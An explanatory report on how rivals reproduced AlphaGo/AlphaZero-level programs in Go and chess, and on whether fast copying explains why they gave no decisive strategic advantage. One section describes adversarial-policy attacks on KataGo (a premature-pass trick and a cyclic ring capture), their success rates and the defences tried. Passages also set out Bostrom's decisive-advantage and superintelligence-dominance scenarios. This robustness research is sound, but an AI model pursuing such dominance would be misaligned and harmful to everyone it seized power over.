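# How quickly rivals copy superhuman narrow AI systems, and whether that is why such systems gave no decisive edge

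## What does it mean for a rival to copy a superhuman narrow system?

Between 2016 and 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, built the world's strongest programs for several hard tasks. AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. In 2017 AlphaZero beat champion programs at chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than any earlier method. Within a few years anyone could download programs that were about as good at these tasks, or better, and DeepMind's lead had not given it lasting power over its rivals. This may be because others caught up so fast, but the lead might have come to little even if they hadn't.

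A superhuman narrow system is a program that outperforms the best humans at one bounded task and does little else. For tasks where human performance is not a useful benchmark, such as predicting protein structures, the system must outperform every earlier method. "Narrow" describes the trained program, but its training method can apply much more broadly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one learning algorithm used for Go, chess and shogi, with a separate AlphaZero trained for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A rival may therefore want to copy the trained program or the training method, which could be useful for other tasks.

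### Reproduction, adoption and overtaking

Reproduction means building a system of about the same measured ability without the original's code or trained weights. The weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the system without training it. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, had to reproduce AlphaZero for Go at Facebook because DeepMind had released neither its code nor its models. DeepMind's papers also left out some settings, including a constant that controls how widely the program explores unfamiliar moves, so the Facebook team had to pick its own values.

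Adoption means adding an idea, code or weights from one system to another existing system, as the developers of the chess program Stockfish did with neural networks. An adopter keeps the strengths of its own program, so it may need only one piece of the original.

A rival overtakes the first developer when its system does better on the chosen measure, whether through reproduction, adoption, or an independent approach. The route greatly affects the resources needed to catch up, but it matters much less for whether the first developer is still ahead.

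### When the clock starts, and what counts as a match

The lag is the time from a stated starting event to the first rival that matches the system on a stated measure. The choice of event and the choice of measure can each change the answer by years. In an invented example, a laboratory's program beats the human world champion in March of year 1. The laboratory publishes its method in March of year 2 and releases the weights in March of year 3. A rival's program beats the same champion in December of year 2, and an improved version ties the laboratory's original program in a long match in September of year 3.

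| Clock starts at | Lag until the rival beats the champion | Lag until the rival equals the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First demonstration | 21 months | 30 months |
| Published method | 9 months | 18 months |
| Released weights | none: the rival was 3 months early | 6 months |

Copying can truthfully be called fast or slow here, because it took six months from publication but two and a half years from the first demonstration. The time from publication measures how hard the published method is to follow. For questions about power, it is better to count from the first demonstration, because the owner already had the advantage while the method was still secret.

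Measurements of how long a rival took to copy a system can start from too late a date if the first version was kept secret. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the example of public-key cryptography. Academics discovered two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, and it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s.

The exclusive period is the time in which only the first developer can use the capability. In the invented case, on the stricter measure, it lasts 24 months from the demonstration and ends when the laboratory gives its weights away, six months before any rival builds an equal system. Publishing the method does not necessarily end the exclusive period. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that implementing someone else's idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have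 an effective monopoly for a while even if the idea is free for anyone to use.

Deciding when a rival has "matched" a system is just as hard, as ELF OpenGo shows. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. It also beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source Go program, by 980 games to 18. Its developers called their final model only "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's models of the same size. The 20 wins establish that the program was superhuman, but two superhuman programs of different strength might both win all 20, so the result can't show which is stronger. The Leela Zero score only compares ELF OpenGo with another follower of DeepMind. Measuring the lag requires a comparison with DeepMind's own models, which had to be indirect because none was available to play against.

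Lags between rivals are easier to measure in games than in other software. Clear examples from large software projects are hard to find, according to Bostrom's book, because software usually comes out in instalments and competing products seldom do exactly the same things.

### Reading an Elo difference

For games there is at least a common scale. An Elo difference is a gap in playing strength that translates into an expected score, where a win counts one point and a draw half a point. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

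expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 100, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. For d = 400, the power is 10^(−1), or 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%. CHANCE's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* expresses the 400-point gap as odds of ten to one.

The 400 in the Elo formula is partly an accident. According to the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a round number of points was supposed to stand for a 75% score. A 75% score needs an exponent of about 0.477, and one half, which gives 76%, was close enough. American chess already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and dividing 200 by 400 gives the exponent of one half.

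AlphaZero's first published matches produced about the same gaps as the two worked examples. Against Stockfish it won 28 games and drew 72, scoring 64 points out of 100 for a gap of about 100 Elo. Against the shogi program Elmo it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8, scoring 91 points for a gap of about 400. The chess gap is much smaller even though AlphaZero never lost to Stockfish. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the many draws in top-level chess, which compress the scale.

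An Elo rating is meaningful only for a particular pool of players under particular conditions, especially computing time. In Tian and colleagues' tests, doubling how much their final model searched before each move still added about 200 Elo. A rival could match a stronger program by running a weaker one on more hardware, so a claim that two programs are equal means little without the hardware and time per move.

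### How a game program chooses a move

The chess and Go cases also turn on what exactly there was to copy, and that requires some idea of how these programs work.

For decades the strongest chess programs used alpha-beta search with an evaluation function. The program builds a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, and so on, as far ahead as it can. The evaluation function then scores the position at the end of each line. In the Stockfish that AlphaZero played, the function was a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as material, piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The program works backwards from these scores, with each side always choosing its best move, to get a value for every move it could make now.

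Alpha-beta search lets the program skip replies that can't affect its choice of move. Suppose it has already found a move that keeps the game level, and is examining a second move that lets the opponent win its queen for nothing. Once it finds that reply, it can skip the others, because the second move is already worse than the first. With this and many other shortcuts, Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second.

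AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and won. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. Monte Carlo tree search then makes many passes down the tree from the current position. Each pass favours moves with a high probability from the network, a good average result so far, and few earlier visits. When a pass reaches a new position, the network estimates the outcome, which updates the average for every move on the path. After the last pass, the program plays the move it has visited most.

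Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging might suit a neural network because the network's occasional bad errors tend to cancel out in an average, whereas alpha-beta search carries the largest of them to the top of the tree. The later history of Stockfish helps test how far this possible explanation holds.

The network learns by self-play, meaning that the program trains on games it plays against itself. It starts from random weights. For every position in a game it stores z, the final result (+1, 0 or −1), and π, the shares of the search that went to each move. Training then adjusts the weights θ so as to shrink the quantity

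(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's estimate of the result and p its move probabilities. The first term penalises wrong estimates of the result, the second pulls the network's probabilities towards the moves the search ranked higher, and the third discourages large weights. The search looks further ahead than the network alone, so imitating it improves the network, which in turn makes the next search stronger. In chess this loop ran for nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's own TPU chips generating the games and 64 newer ones training the network.

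The list of ingredients includes no records of human games and no private data. A rival that knows the method and the rules of the game can therefore regenerate the rest, if it can pay for the computing.

### What a decisive edge would be

*Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other respects, great enough for an AI project to achieve "complete world domination". The lead required depends on the state of the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* says that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy.

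The term is still used for the most general systems. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first actor to build superintelligence gains such an advantage by automating AI research, which makes its lead self-reinforcing, and by developing weapons that neutralise everyone else's defences.

A decisive edge is an advantage so large and lasting that rivals can no longer effectively compete with or resist its holder. A company could have one in a single market. Bostrom's version, world domination, is the extreme case. Nobody expected that from a narrow system such as a Go program, so a test on narrow systems also needs this weaker notion.

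How long a lead must last depends on what the holder can do with it in the meantime. In a numerical example from Bostrom's book, two projects are six months apart. Each takes nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside the project does, then three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower completes the first stage, so a six-month lead is decisive. A chess program has no such loop, because getting better at chess doesn't help its owner build the next chess program, let alone anything else.

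### Two explanations for the missing edge

This report tests the claim that rivals caught up with the leader, and that this is why superiority in one domain seldom became lasting power. *Superintelligence* describes this mechanism, comparing imitation to a headwind that slows the leader and helps those behind. The book adds that this effect need not grow as the lead widens, since a follower who is too far behind may no longer be able to understand what the leader is doing. Bostrom's article on openness applies the same reasoning to published AI research. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and it becomes less likely that one of them gets far enough ahead to monopolise the benefits.

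The main alternative explanation is that the tasks themselves offered little power to win. On this view, DeepMind could have kept AlphaZero to itself for twenty years and gained only wins at board games. Predicted protein structures are worth more, but turning one into an approved drug takes much more work, and the firms that already own laboratories and run clinical trials may collect most of the gain. Economists call resources like these laboratories complementary assets. Such assets can also help the innovator. Bostrom notes that a mining company with a new extraction technique can profit from its own ore even if every competitor copies the technique.

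The two explanations predict different outcomes for an owner whose system nobody copied. If copying was the reason such systems gave no decisive edge, this owner would have gained a growing hold over its rivals, but if the reason was the tasks themselves, it would have gained little. We can't observe what would have happened without any copying, but some owners had exclusive use of their systems for long periods, and what they gained is the closest evidence available.

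How fast rivals copy a system may depend on how much its owner could gain from exclusive use. A firm that sees little to gain has less reason to keep its method secret, and then fast copying would result from the task's low value rather than explain why the owner gained no power. But publication alone doesn't prove that the firm saw little to gain. Bostrom observes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, so a firm may give away something valuable to hire and keep the people who made it.

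## How was AlphaZero's strength at Go reproduced?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capturing stones by surrounding them and scoring a point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 had learned partly from human games. In October 2017 DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and became superhuman after three days of self-play. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced that December, used a simpler training process and reached the same level in eight hours. DeepMind never said how many chips played AlphaGo Zero's training games, so AlphaZero may have been faster partly because it used more hardware.

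Since DeepMind had released neither program's code nor its weights, several groups set out at once to build their own from the papers.

| Date | Event | Time since the AlphaGo Zero paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2017 | DeepMind publishes the AlphaGo Zero paper | – |
| 25 October 2017 | Gian-Carlo Pascutto releases the code of Leela Zero | about a week |
| 5 December 2017 | DeepMind posts the AlphaZero preprint | under 2 months |
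| May 2018 | Facebook releases ELF OpenGo with its weights | 7 months |
| February 2019 | Facebook releases a retrained ELF OpenGo; David Wu releases KataGo | 16 months |
| June 2019 | KataGo passes ELF OpenGo after a 19-day training run | 20 months |

ELF OpenGo was the first open-source program with a convincing record against top professionals. It came seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and 26 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

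### Leela Zero and its volunteers

Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, had already written Go and chess programs. His Leela Zero code closely followed the AlphaGo Zero paper and was complete except for the weights. According to its project page, the program would be about as strong as AlphaGo Zero if run with DeepMind's weights on a few TPUs. Recomputing the weights would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware.

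Self-play is easy to divide among many machines because each game is independent. Pascutto estimated that 1,700 ordinary computers could do the work in a year. Volunteers with graphics cards downloaded a small program that connected to the project's server, played games in the background and uploaded the results. The project used these games to train the next network. It began with small networks, which need less computing per move, and enlarged them as they improved. Some volunteers used machines from cloud companies' free trials.

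The project was slow compared with training in a company's data centre. In a February 2019 post for Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, Wu noted that Leela Zero had needed more than a year to reach the top level. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, adds that bugs slowed roughly the first 10–15% of its training. At various points Leela Zero also trained on games that ELF OpenGo's stronger networks had generated, so its later strength was partly reproduced and partly taken from ELF OpenGo. By the end its networks were well ahead of ELF OpenGo's, though they were also twice as deep. Other volunteers adapted the code for chess as Leela Chess Zero.

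### ELF OpenGo and the missing settings

Tian and colleagues at Facebook had the hardware that the volunteers lacked. They used 2,000 Nvidia V100 graphics processors, then common in data centres, to generate about 20 million self-play games, and eight more to train the network.

DeepMind's papers did not give the exploration constant, so Tian and colleagues chose 1.5 after short training runs with different values. The papers also left out the size of the "virtual loss", a temporary penalty on a move that one part of the program is already examining, which keeps other parts from all examining it at the same time. Tian and colleagues set it to 1. With a value of 0.1, the program won only 22% of its games against the version with 1, a loss of about 220 Elo, while 0.5 made almost no difference. A bad guess could therefore weaken the program considerably, but a team with enough GPUs could find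 a good value by trial and error.

The AlphaZero preprint helped with the larger problem of speed, so copying DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo Zero work took much less computing. In AlphaGo Zero's training, each new network had to beat the current one in a test before it could generate games, and in Facebook's version of that scheme the machines threw away their unfinished games whenever a new network took over. This worked badly on GPUs, because a game took about an hour and a new network arrived every 10 to 15 minutes. AlphaZero dropped the test, so a machine could switch networks in the middle of a game. The change gave Facebook more than five times as many self-play games from the same hardware. In a small trial, a network trained for twelve hours with AlphaZero's method beat one trained with AlphaGo Zero's by 100 games to 0.

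A prototype from April 2018 set both the 20:0 record against professionals and the 980:18 record against Leela Zero. The professionals were Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. They had unlimited time, and Facebook offered them significant extra pay for a win. The prototype had 50 seconds a move on one GPU. Its developers had changed the code during training and could not have produced the same model again, so they trained the final model from scratch.

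If the games were independent, twenty straight wins imply with 95% confidence that the prototype would beat such players at least 86% of the time. That puts it at least about 300 Elo above them, and the results set no upper limit. The final model was stronger, but it is unclear by how much. Tian and colleagues put the gap at about 150 Elo, which should give a score of 70%. Yet they and Facebook AI Research (2019) also report a 60% win rate against the prototype at the end of training, which corresponds to only 70 Elo. Both figures could be right, because Tian and colleagues took the final model from a somewhat earlier point in the run, and the model's strength fluctuated throughout.

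The final model never played DeepMind's own models. The evidence that it was comparable to AlphaZero is that Facebook used a network of the same size and nearly the same method, and the resulting program beat every available opponent. It could still have been 100 or 200 Elo stronger or weaker than AlphaZero, but that hardly matters to whether DeepMind still had the only superhuman Go program.

Facebook also released the 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate models because most researchers could not afford to repeat the training, even with the code.

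### How KataGo cut the computing

Wu began KataGo as a personal project, and Jane Street provided the computing. His first release, in February 2019, played at a strong professional and possibly superhuman level. A later 19-day run, using an average of 26 to 27 V100 GPUs, surpassed ELF OpenGo's final model. Like AlphaZero, it started from random play and used no human games. It needed less computing mostly because it got more information out of each game.

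**Playout cap randomization** varies the number of playouts, or passes down the search tree, from turn to turn. AlphaZero's network needs many finished games to learn to estimate who is winning, because each game gives only one result. These games can be quick and of slightly lower quality. The network also has to learn to predict good moves, which requires deep searches because a shallow search seldom improves on its initial prediction. KataGo initially ran a full search of 600 playouts on a random quarter of turns and a fast search of 100 on the rest. It learned only from the turns with a full search.

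The average turn then uses 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 playouts. The same amount of computing produces about 2.7 times as many games as using 600 every time, but only two-thirds as many deeply searched positions. Wu tested five fixed numbers of playouts, from 100 to 600, and randomly varying the number beat all of them.

**Policy target pruning.** To discover unexpected moves, AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. A good surprise can still look bad on the first try, and the search then abandons it. KataGo therefore guarantees every move that it has tried a minimum number of playouts,

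forced playouts = √(2 × p × n)

where p is the move's probability after the noise and n is the number of playouts so far. A move with a probability of 1% gets about three after 600 playouts. Most of these moves really are bad, and a network that imitates the search would learn to waste attention on them. KataGo therefore removes the forced playouts from the training data before learning, except where the search would have chosen the move anyway.

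The networks in these programs are convolutional, so each layer works out what is happening at a point from the points close by, and information needs many layers to cross the board. But in Go, a fight in one corner can depend on a threat in another. KataGo's global pooling layers calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and feed them back to every point, so the network can take distant events into account.

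AlphaZero learns only who won each game. KataGo is also trained to predict the final score and who will own each point at the end. If the program lost because it misjudged one region, the ownership error directly identifies that region, which the network would otherwise have to infer from the result.

KataGo also predicts the opponent's next reply and receives some facts about Go as inputs, such as which stones the opponent can capture in a "ladder", a long forced sequence. To measure each addition's contribution, Wu trained versions for about two days, each missing one component, and rated them after equal amounts of self-play. The full program reached 1,329 Elo on this scale.

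| Component left out | Elo without it | Speed-up from having it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playout cap randomization | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |

Together, the speed-ups multiply to a factor of about 9.1. The first four, which could work in other games, contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two that rely on knowledge of Go contribute a factor of 2.6.

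The total saving was larger. ELF OpenGo and KataGo both trained on V100s, so their computing can be compared directly:

ELF OpenGo: 2,000 GPUs × 13.5 days ÷ 365 = 74 GPU-years

KataGo: 27 GPUs × 19 days ÷ 365 = 1.4 GPU-years

The ratio is a little over 50. The 13.5 days cover training up to the point from which Facebook took its final model; the whole run lasted about 16 days. Wu's other estimate, based on how often each program ran its network and adjusted for the network's size, is also about 50. That leaves a factor of more than five that the two-day tests do not account for. Wu suspects that the tests understate the gains, since several techniques helped more as training went on, and he attributes some of the rest to differences in engineering.

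AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 TPUs for several days, about 41 TPU-years by Wu's count. Tian and colleagues estimated that each of their GPUs played about one training move a second, against 2.5 for a TPU in AlphaGo Zero's training. Comparing Facebook's 74 GPU-years directly with DeepMind's 41 TPU-years would therefore exaggerate how much more computation Facebook used.

KataGo beat ELF OpenGo by a modest margin, winning 239, 246 and 254 games in three matches of 400, each with different limits on time or search. The estimated gaps were 69 to 96 Elo. The fiftyfold saving in computation was for slightly exceeding ELF's level a year later, with ELF's code, weights and published lessons available. Further improvement took much more computation. By 2022 volunteers had taken over KataGo's training, and its networks had used more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the 19-day run.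 These later networks are very likely stronger than anything DeepMind described in 2017, but this is an inference, because DeepMind's networks aren't available to play against.

KataGo is still being developed, with a new release in August 2026, and researchers use it as a standard tool. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats it as the closest precedent for training a chess program on limited hardware, but warns that the best division between fast and full searches may differ from game to game. *Matilda* (2026) combines KataGo's search with a second KataGo network that imitates human players. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position from KataGo's ownership predictions, which Wu had added to speed up training and which AlphaZero's network does not make.

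### Programs that stayed private

Companies were building strong Go programs in the same years and publishing little about them. In February 2019 Tian and colleagues listed FineArt, Golaxy, DeepZen, Dolbaram and Baduki as proprietary counterparts to the open projects. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) dates Tencent's FineArt to 2017 and Beijing Shenke Technology's Golaxy to 2018. DeepZen came from the makers of Zen, a Japanese program that won gold at the 2009 Computer Olympiad.

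None of these dates shows when a program reached AlphaGo Zero's level. One of the companies may have reached it before Facebook, which would mean DeepMind's exclusive period ended earlier than the public record suggests. If ELF OpenGo counts as a match, that period lasted at most seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Private developers may also have found some of KataGo's improvements independently. Wu noticed that Golaxy seemed able to predict scores, although he knew of no publication of its methods.

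### A weakness that the copies share

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary plays thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict the replies. It trains first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones, which was possible because KataGo's developers publish its whole training history.

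The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing that KataGo had used. Wang and colleagues then blocked this tactic with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

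This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 playouts a move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% at ten million playouts, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary is otherwise a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can represent this circle, so "superhuman" here describes results against ordinary opponents and doesn't guarantee a win against one that has studied the program.

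The other programs have the same weakness. The adversary, without further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, far more than such a poor player should. Humans did better with the same method. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt.

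KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 playouts. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries. The first was KataGo's own, after more than twice as much training on attack positions. For the second, they alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case the weakness came from using convolutional networks.

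| Defended program | Playouts per move | Games won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

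All the attacks in the table are variants of the ring. The defences made attacks harder, and deeper search sometimes stopped one, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows. None made a program nearly as robust as a human player, who can easily learn to handle these positions. Since the weakness survived a change of network type, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake. If so, the followers reproduced the flaw along with the strength because they used DeepMind's training method. DeepMind's original networks probably have a similar problem, though outsiders cannot check. Wang and colleagues cite another team's attack, which won 65% of games against a private replica of AlphaZero at 800 playouts.

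The attack on KataGo depended on open access, because the attacking program had to train against a copy of KataGo. FineArt's weights were secret, but people still beat it with a trick that the attacking program had found against KataGo. A system with hidden weights is therefore still vulnerable once rivals release a similar one, because opponents can look for weaknesses in the released system and try them on the hidden one.

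## How did chess engines absorb neural networks?

A machine beat the world chess champion almost twenty years before one did so in Go, and rivals took much longer to catch up with it. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Like other chess programs, it used alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation function, but it ran on hardware that nobody else had. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, each able to evaluate 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. An ordinary processor needed up to 40,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run 100 billion instructions a second to match one chip. The whole machine averaged 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*.

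IBM retired Deep Blue after the match. Its rivals already knew the general method, but had to wait for faster processors and write better software. In 2002 and 2003, world champions drew matches against programs running on much smaller computers. Deep Fritz, a program that the German company ChessBase sold to the public, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in Bonn. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) gives the match dates as 25 November to 5 December 2006. According to Coding Horror's *Chess*, Deep Fritz ran on a computer with two Intel dual-core processors and examined about eight million positions a second, which is one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed.

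That makes the lag nine and a half years if the measure is beating the world champion in a match. It could be closer to five and a half, because Deep Blue won by only one point and the program that drew in 2002 may have been just as strong. Deep Blue never played again, so nobody could compare the two programs directly.

### AlphaZero's match against Stockfish

By 2017 the best chess engines were far stronger than any human. One of the best was Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop. AlphaZero beat it that December without losing a game, and 25 of its 28 wins came as White, which moves first. Silver and colleagues gave each program one minute per move. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, and Stockfish had 64 processor threads and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed.

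Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to these conditions. Stockfish normally varies the time it spends on each move, and a fixed minute per move prevented that. One gigabyte of memory was far too little for 64 threads, and the version of Stockfish was a year old. Others pointed out that four TPUs could do much more arithmetic than the processors running Stockfish, although the two kinds of chip are hard to compare.

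DeepMind answered most of this in its full paper, published in *Science* in December 2018, with a new match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a library of opening moves.

A score of 574.5 out of 1,000 corresponds to a gap of about 52 Elo, compared with 100 in the first match. The original conditions may therefore have exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, though the longer thinking time could account for some of the difference, since slower games produce more draws. Either way, AlphaZero was better than the Stockfish of 2017, by a margin that Stockfish's developers could hope to make up. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* equates 100 Elo with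 about two years of the engine's ordinary progress at the time.

### Leela Chess Zero

Volunteers began rebuilding AlphaZero's chess program within weeks of the preprint. Gary Linscott, who had helped write Stockfish and had built its testing system, adapted the code of the Go program Leela Zero for chess in early 2018. Volunteers' computers again played the training games. A team around Alexander Lyashuk soon rewrote the engine to make it faster.

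The new engine, Leela Chess Zero (Leela), entered the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in April 2018. In TCEC, engines play through a series of divisions on the organisers' hardware, and the best two meet in a 100-game superfinal. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* lists its later results. Leela won the fourth division in August 2018. In the next season it won the third, second and first divisions, then lost the superfinal to Stockfish by one point. It won its first title in May 2019.

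| TCEC superfinal | Winner | Runner-up | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 50½–49½ |
| May 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 53½–46½ |
| October 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 54½–45½ |
| April 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 52½–47½ |
| July 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 53½–46½ |
| October 2020 | Stockfish with a neural network | Leela | 54½–45½ |

A reproduction of AlphaZero's method was therefore the champion 17 months after the preprint. It is harder to say whether it was as strong as AlphaZero. DeepMind never released AlphaZero's weights or entered it in a public tournament, so the two have to be compared through Stockfish. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8, released in late 2016, by 52 to 100 Elo. At about 50 Elo a year, the Stockfish of February 2019 would have been roughly 110 Elo stronger than Stockfish 8. Leela was almost level with this newer version, so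 it had probably reached AlphaZero's published strength by then. The estimate is rough, because the hardware differed and an engine's measured gains tend to be larger against its own older versions than against other opponents.

The same figures suggest that Stockfish had also caught up with the published AlphaZero by 2019, without a neural network. Until August 2020 it used the kind of hand-written evaluation that AlphaZero had beaten, yet it won three of the five superfinals the table lists before that date. Its volunteers had kept improving their existing method while others rebuilt AlphaZero's.

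AllieStein, the runner-up in October 2019, also used a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, but its developers trained the network on existing games instead of starting from random play. By then two separate projects had reached the superfinal with engines of AlphaZero's general type.

### A neural network small enough for Stockfish

To replace Stockfish's evaluation function with a neural network, its developers needed one that could run tens of millions of times a second on an ordinary processor (CPU). A network like AlphaZero's takes so long to evaluate a position that Stockfish's alpha-beta search would examine too few positions.

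The solution came from computer shogi, where the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu introduced the "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, in 2018. Strong shogi engines, including YaneuraOu, soon combined it with a search based on Stockfish's. In 2019 Hisayori Noda (Nodchip) brought the network to chess by adding it to Stockfish 10, partly to thank the Stockfish project. That June YaneuraOu's author, Motohiro Isozaki, predicted a gain of about 100 Elo. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, few chess programmers took much notice until Henk Drost promoted the idea on a chess programming forum in May 2020.

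**Inputs.** The first chess version of NNUE has two halves, one for each king. An input in the white king's half stands for a combination such as "white king on e1, white knight on g1", and is 1 if that is true on the board and 0 if not. There are 64 possible squares for the king, 64 for the other piece, and ten kinds of other piece (five for each colour, leaving out the kings). With one unused input per king square, left over from a shogi rule that lets players put captured pieces back on the board, each half has

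64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs

Almost all of the inputs are 0. A game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings, so only 30 inputs in each half are 1.

In the first layer, each input has 256 weights. For each half, the program adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1, plus some fixed starting values, and stores the 256 totals. Muller and Dermont point out in *256 in NNUE?* that this takes no multiplication, because every input is either 0 or 1. The layer contains 10.5 million weights, nearly all of the network's weights, but after most moves the program needs only a small fraction of them.

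Suppose White opens by moving the knight from g1 to f3. In the white king's half, the input for "white king on e1, white knight on g1" changes to 0 and the one for "white king on e1, white knight on f3" changes to 1. The two corresponding inputs change in the black king's half, where the king is on e8, so 4 of the 82,048 inputs change in total. For each half, the program subtracts the knight's old 256 weights from the totals and adds the new ones, which takes 1,024 additions and subtractions altogether. Adding up both halves from scratch would take 30 × 256 × 2 = 15,360, fifteen times as many.

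A capture changes one more input in each half, because a piece leaves the board. Moving a king takes more computation. Every input in that king's half includes the king's position, so the program has to add up the whole half again. The other half stays the same unless the king captures a piece or castles, which also moves a rook.

The two sets of totals form a list of 512 numbers, starting with the set for the side to move. The three remaining layers are small and turn this list into 32 numbers, then another 32, and finally one, the score of the position. This takes 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications.

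**Low-precision arithmetic.** The program stores the first layer's totals as 16-bit whole numbers, then limits them to between 0 and 127 so that each fits in 8 bits. The weights of the later layers are also 8-bit numbers. A single 256-bit instruction on a modern CPU can process 32 of these 8-bit values at once. The rounding loses some accuracy but makes each evaluation much faster.

NNUE suits alpha-beta search because the search moves through the tree one move at a time, so each new position differs only slightly from one just evaluated. Alpha-beta search also needs one position's score before it can determine whether to skip the next. A graphics processor works best on large batches of positions, and sending it a single small job would take longer than the calculation itself. Leela's search can collect positions into batches and use a much larger network.

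According to Copeland, Stockfish with NNUE examined about 50 million positions a second, half as many as before but still 500 times as many as Leela. It played better because the more accurate scores more than made up for the lost speed. Silver and colleagues had suggested that averaging suits neural networks because alpha-beta search carries their worst errors to the top of the tree. Stockfish's improvement weakens that suggestion, since those errors were tolerable with a small network and a very deep search. The suggestion could still be right about large networks like AlphaZero's, which are too slow for a fair trial with alpha-beta.

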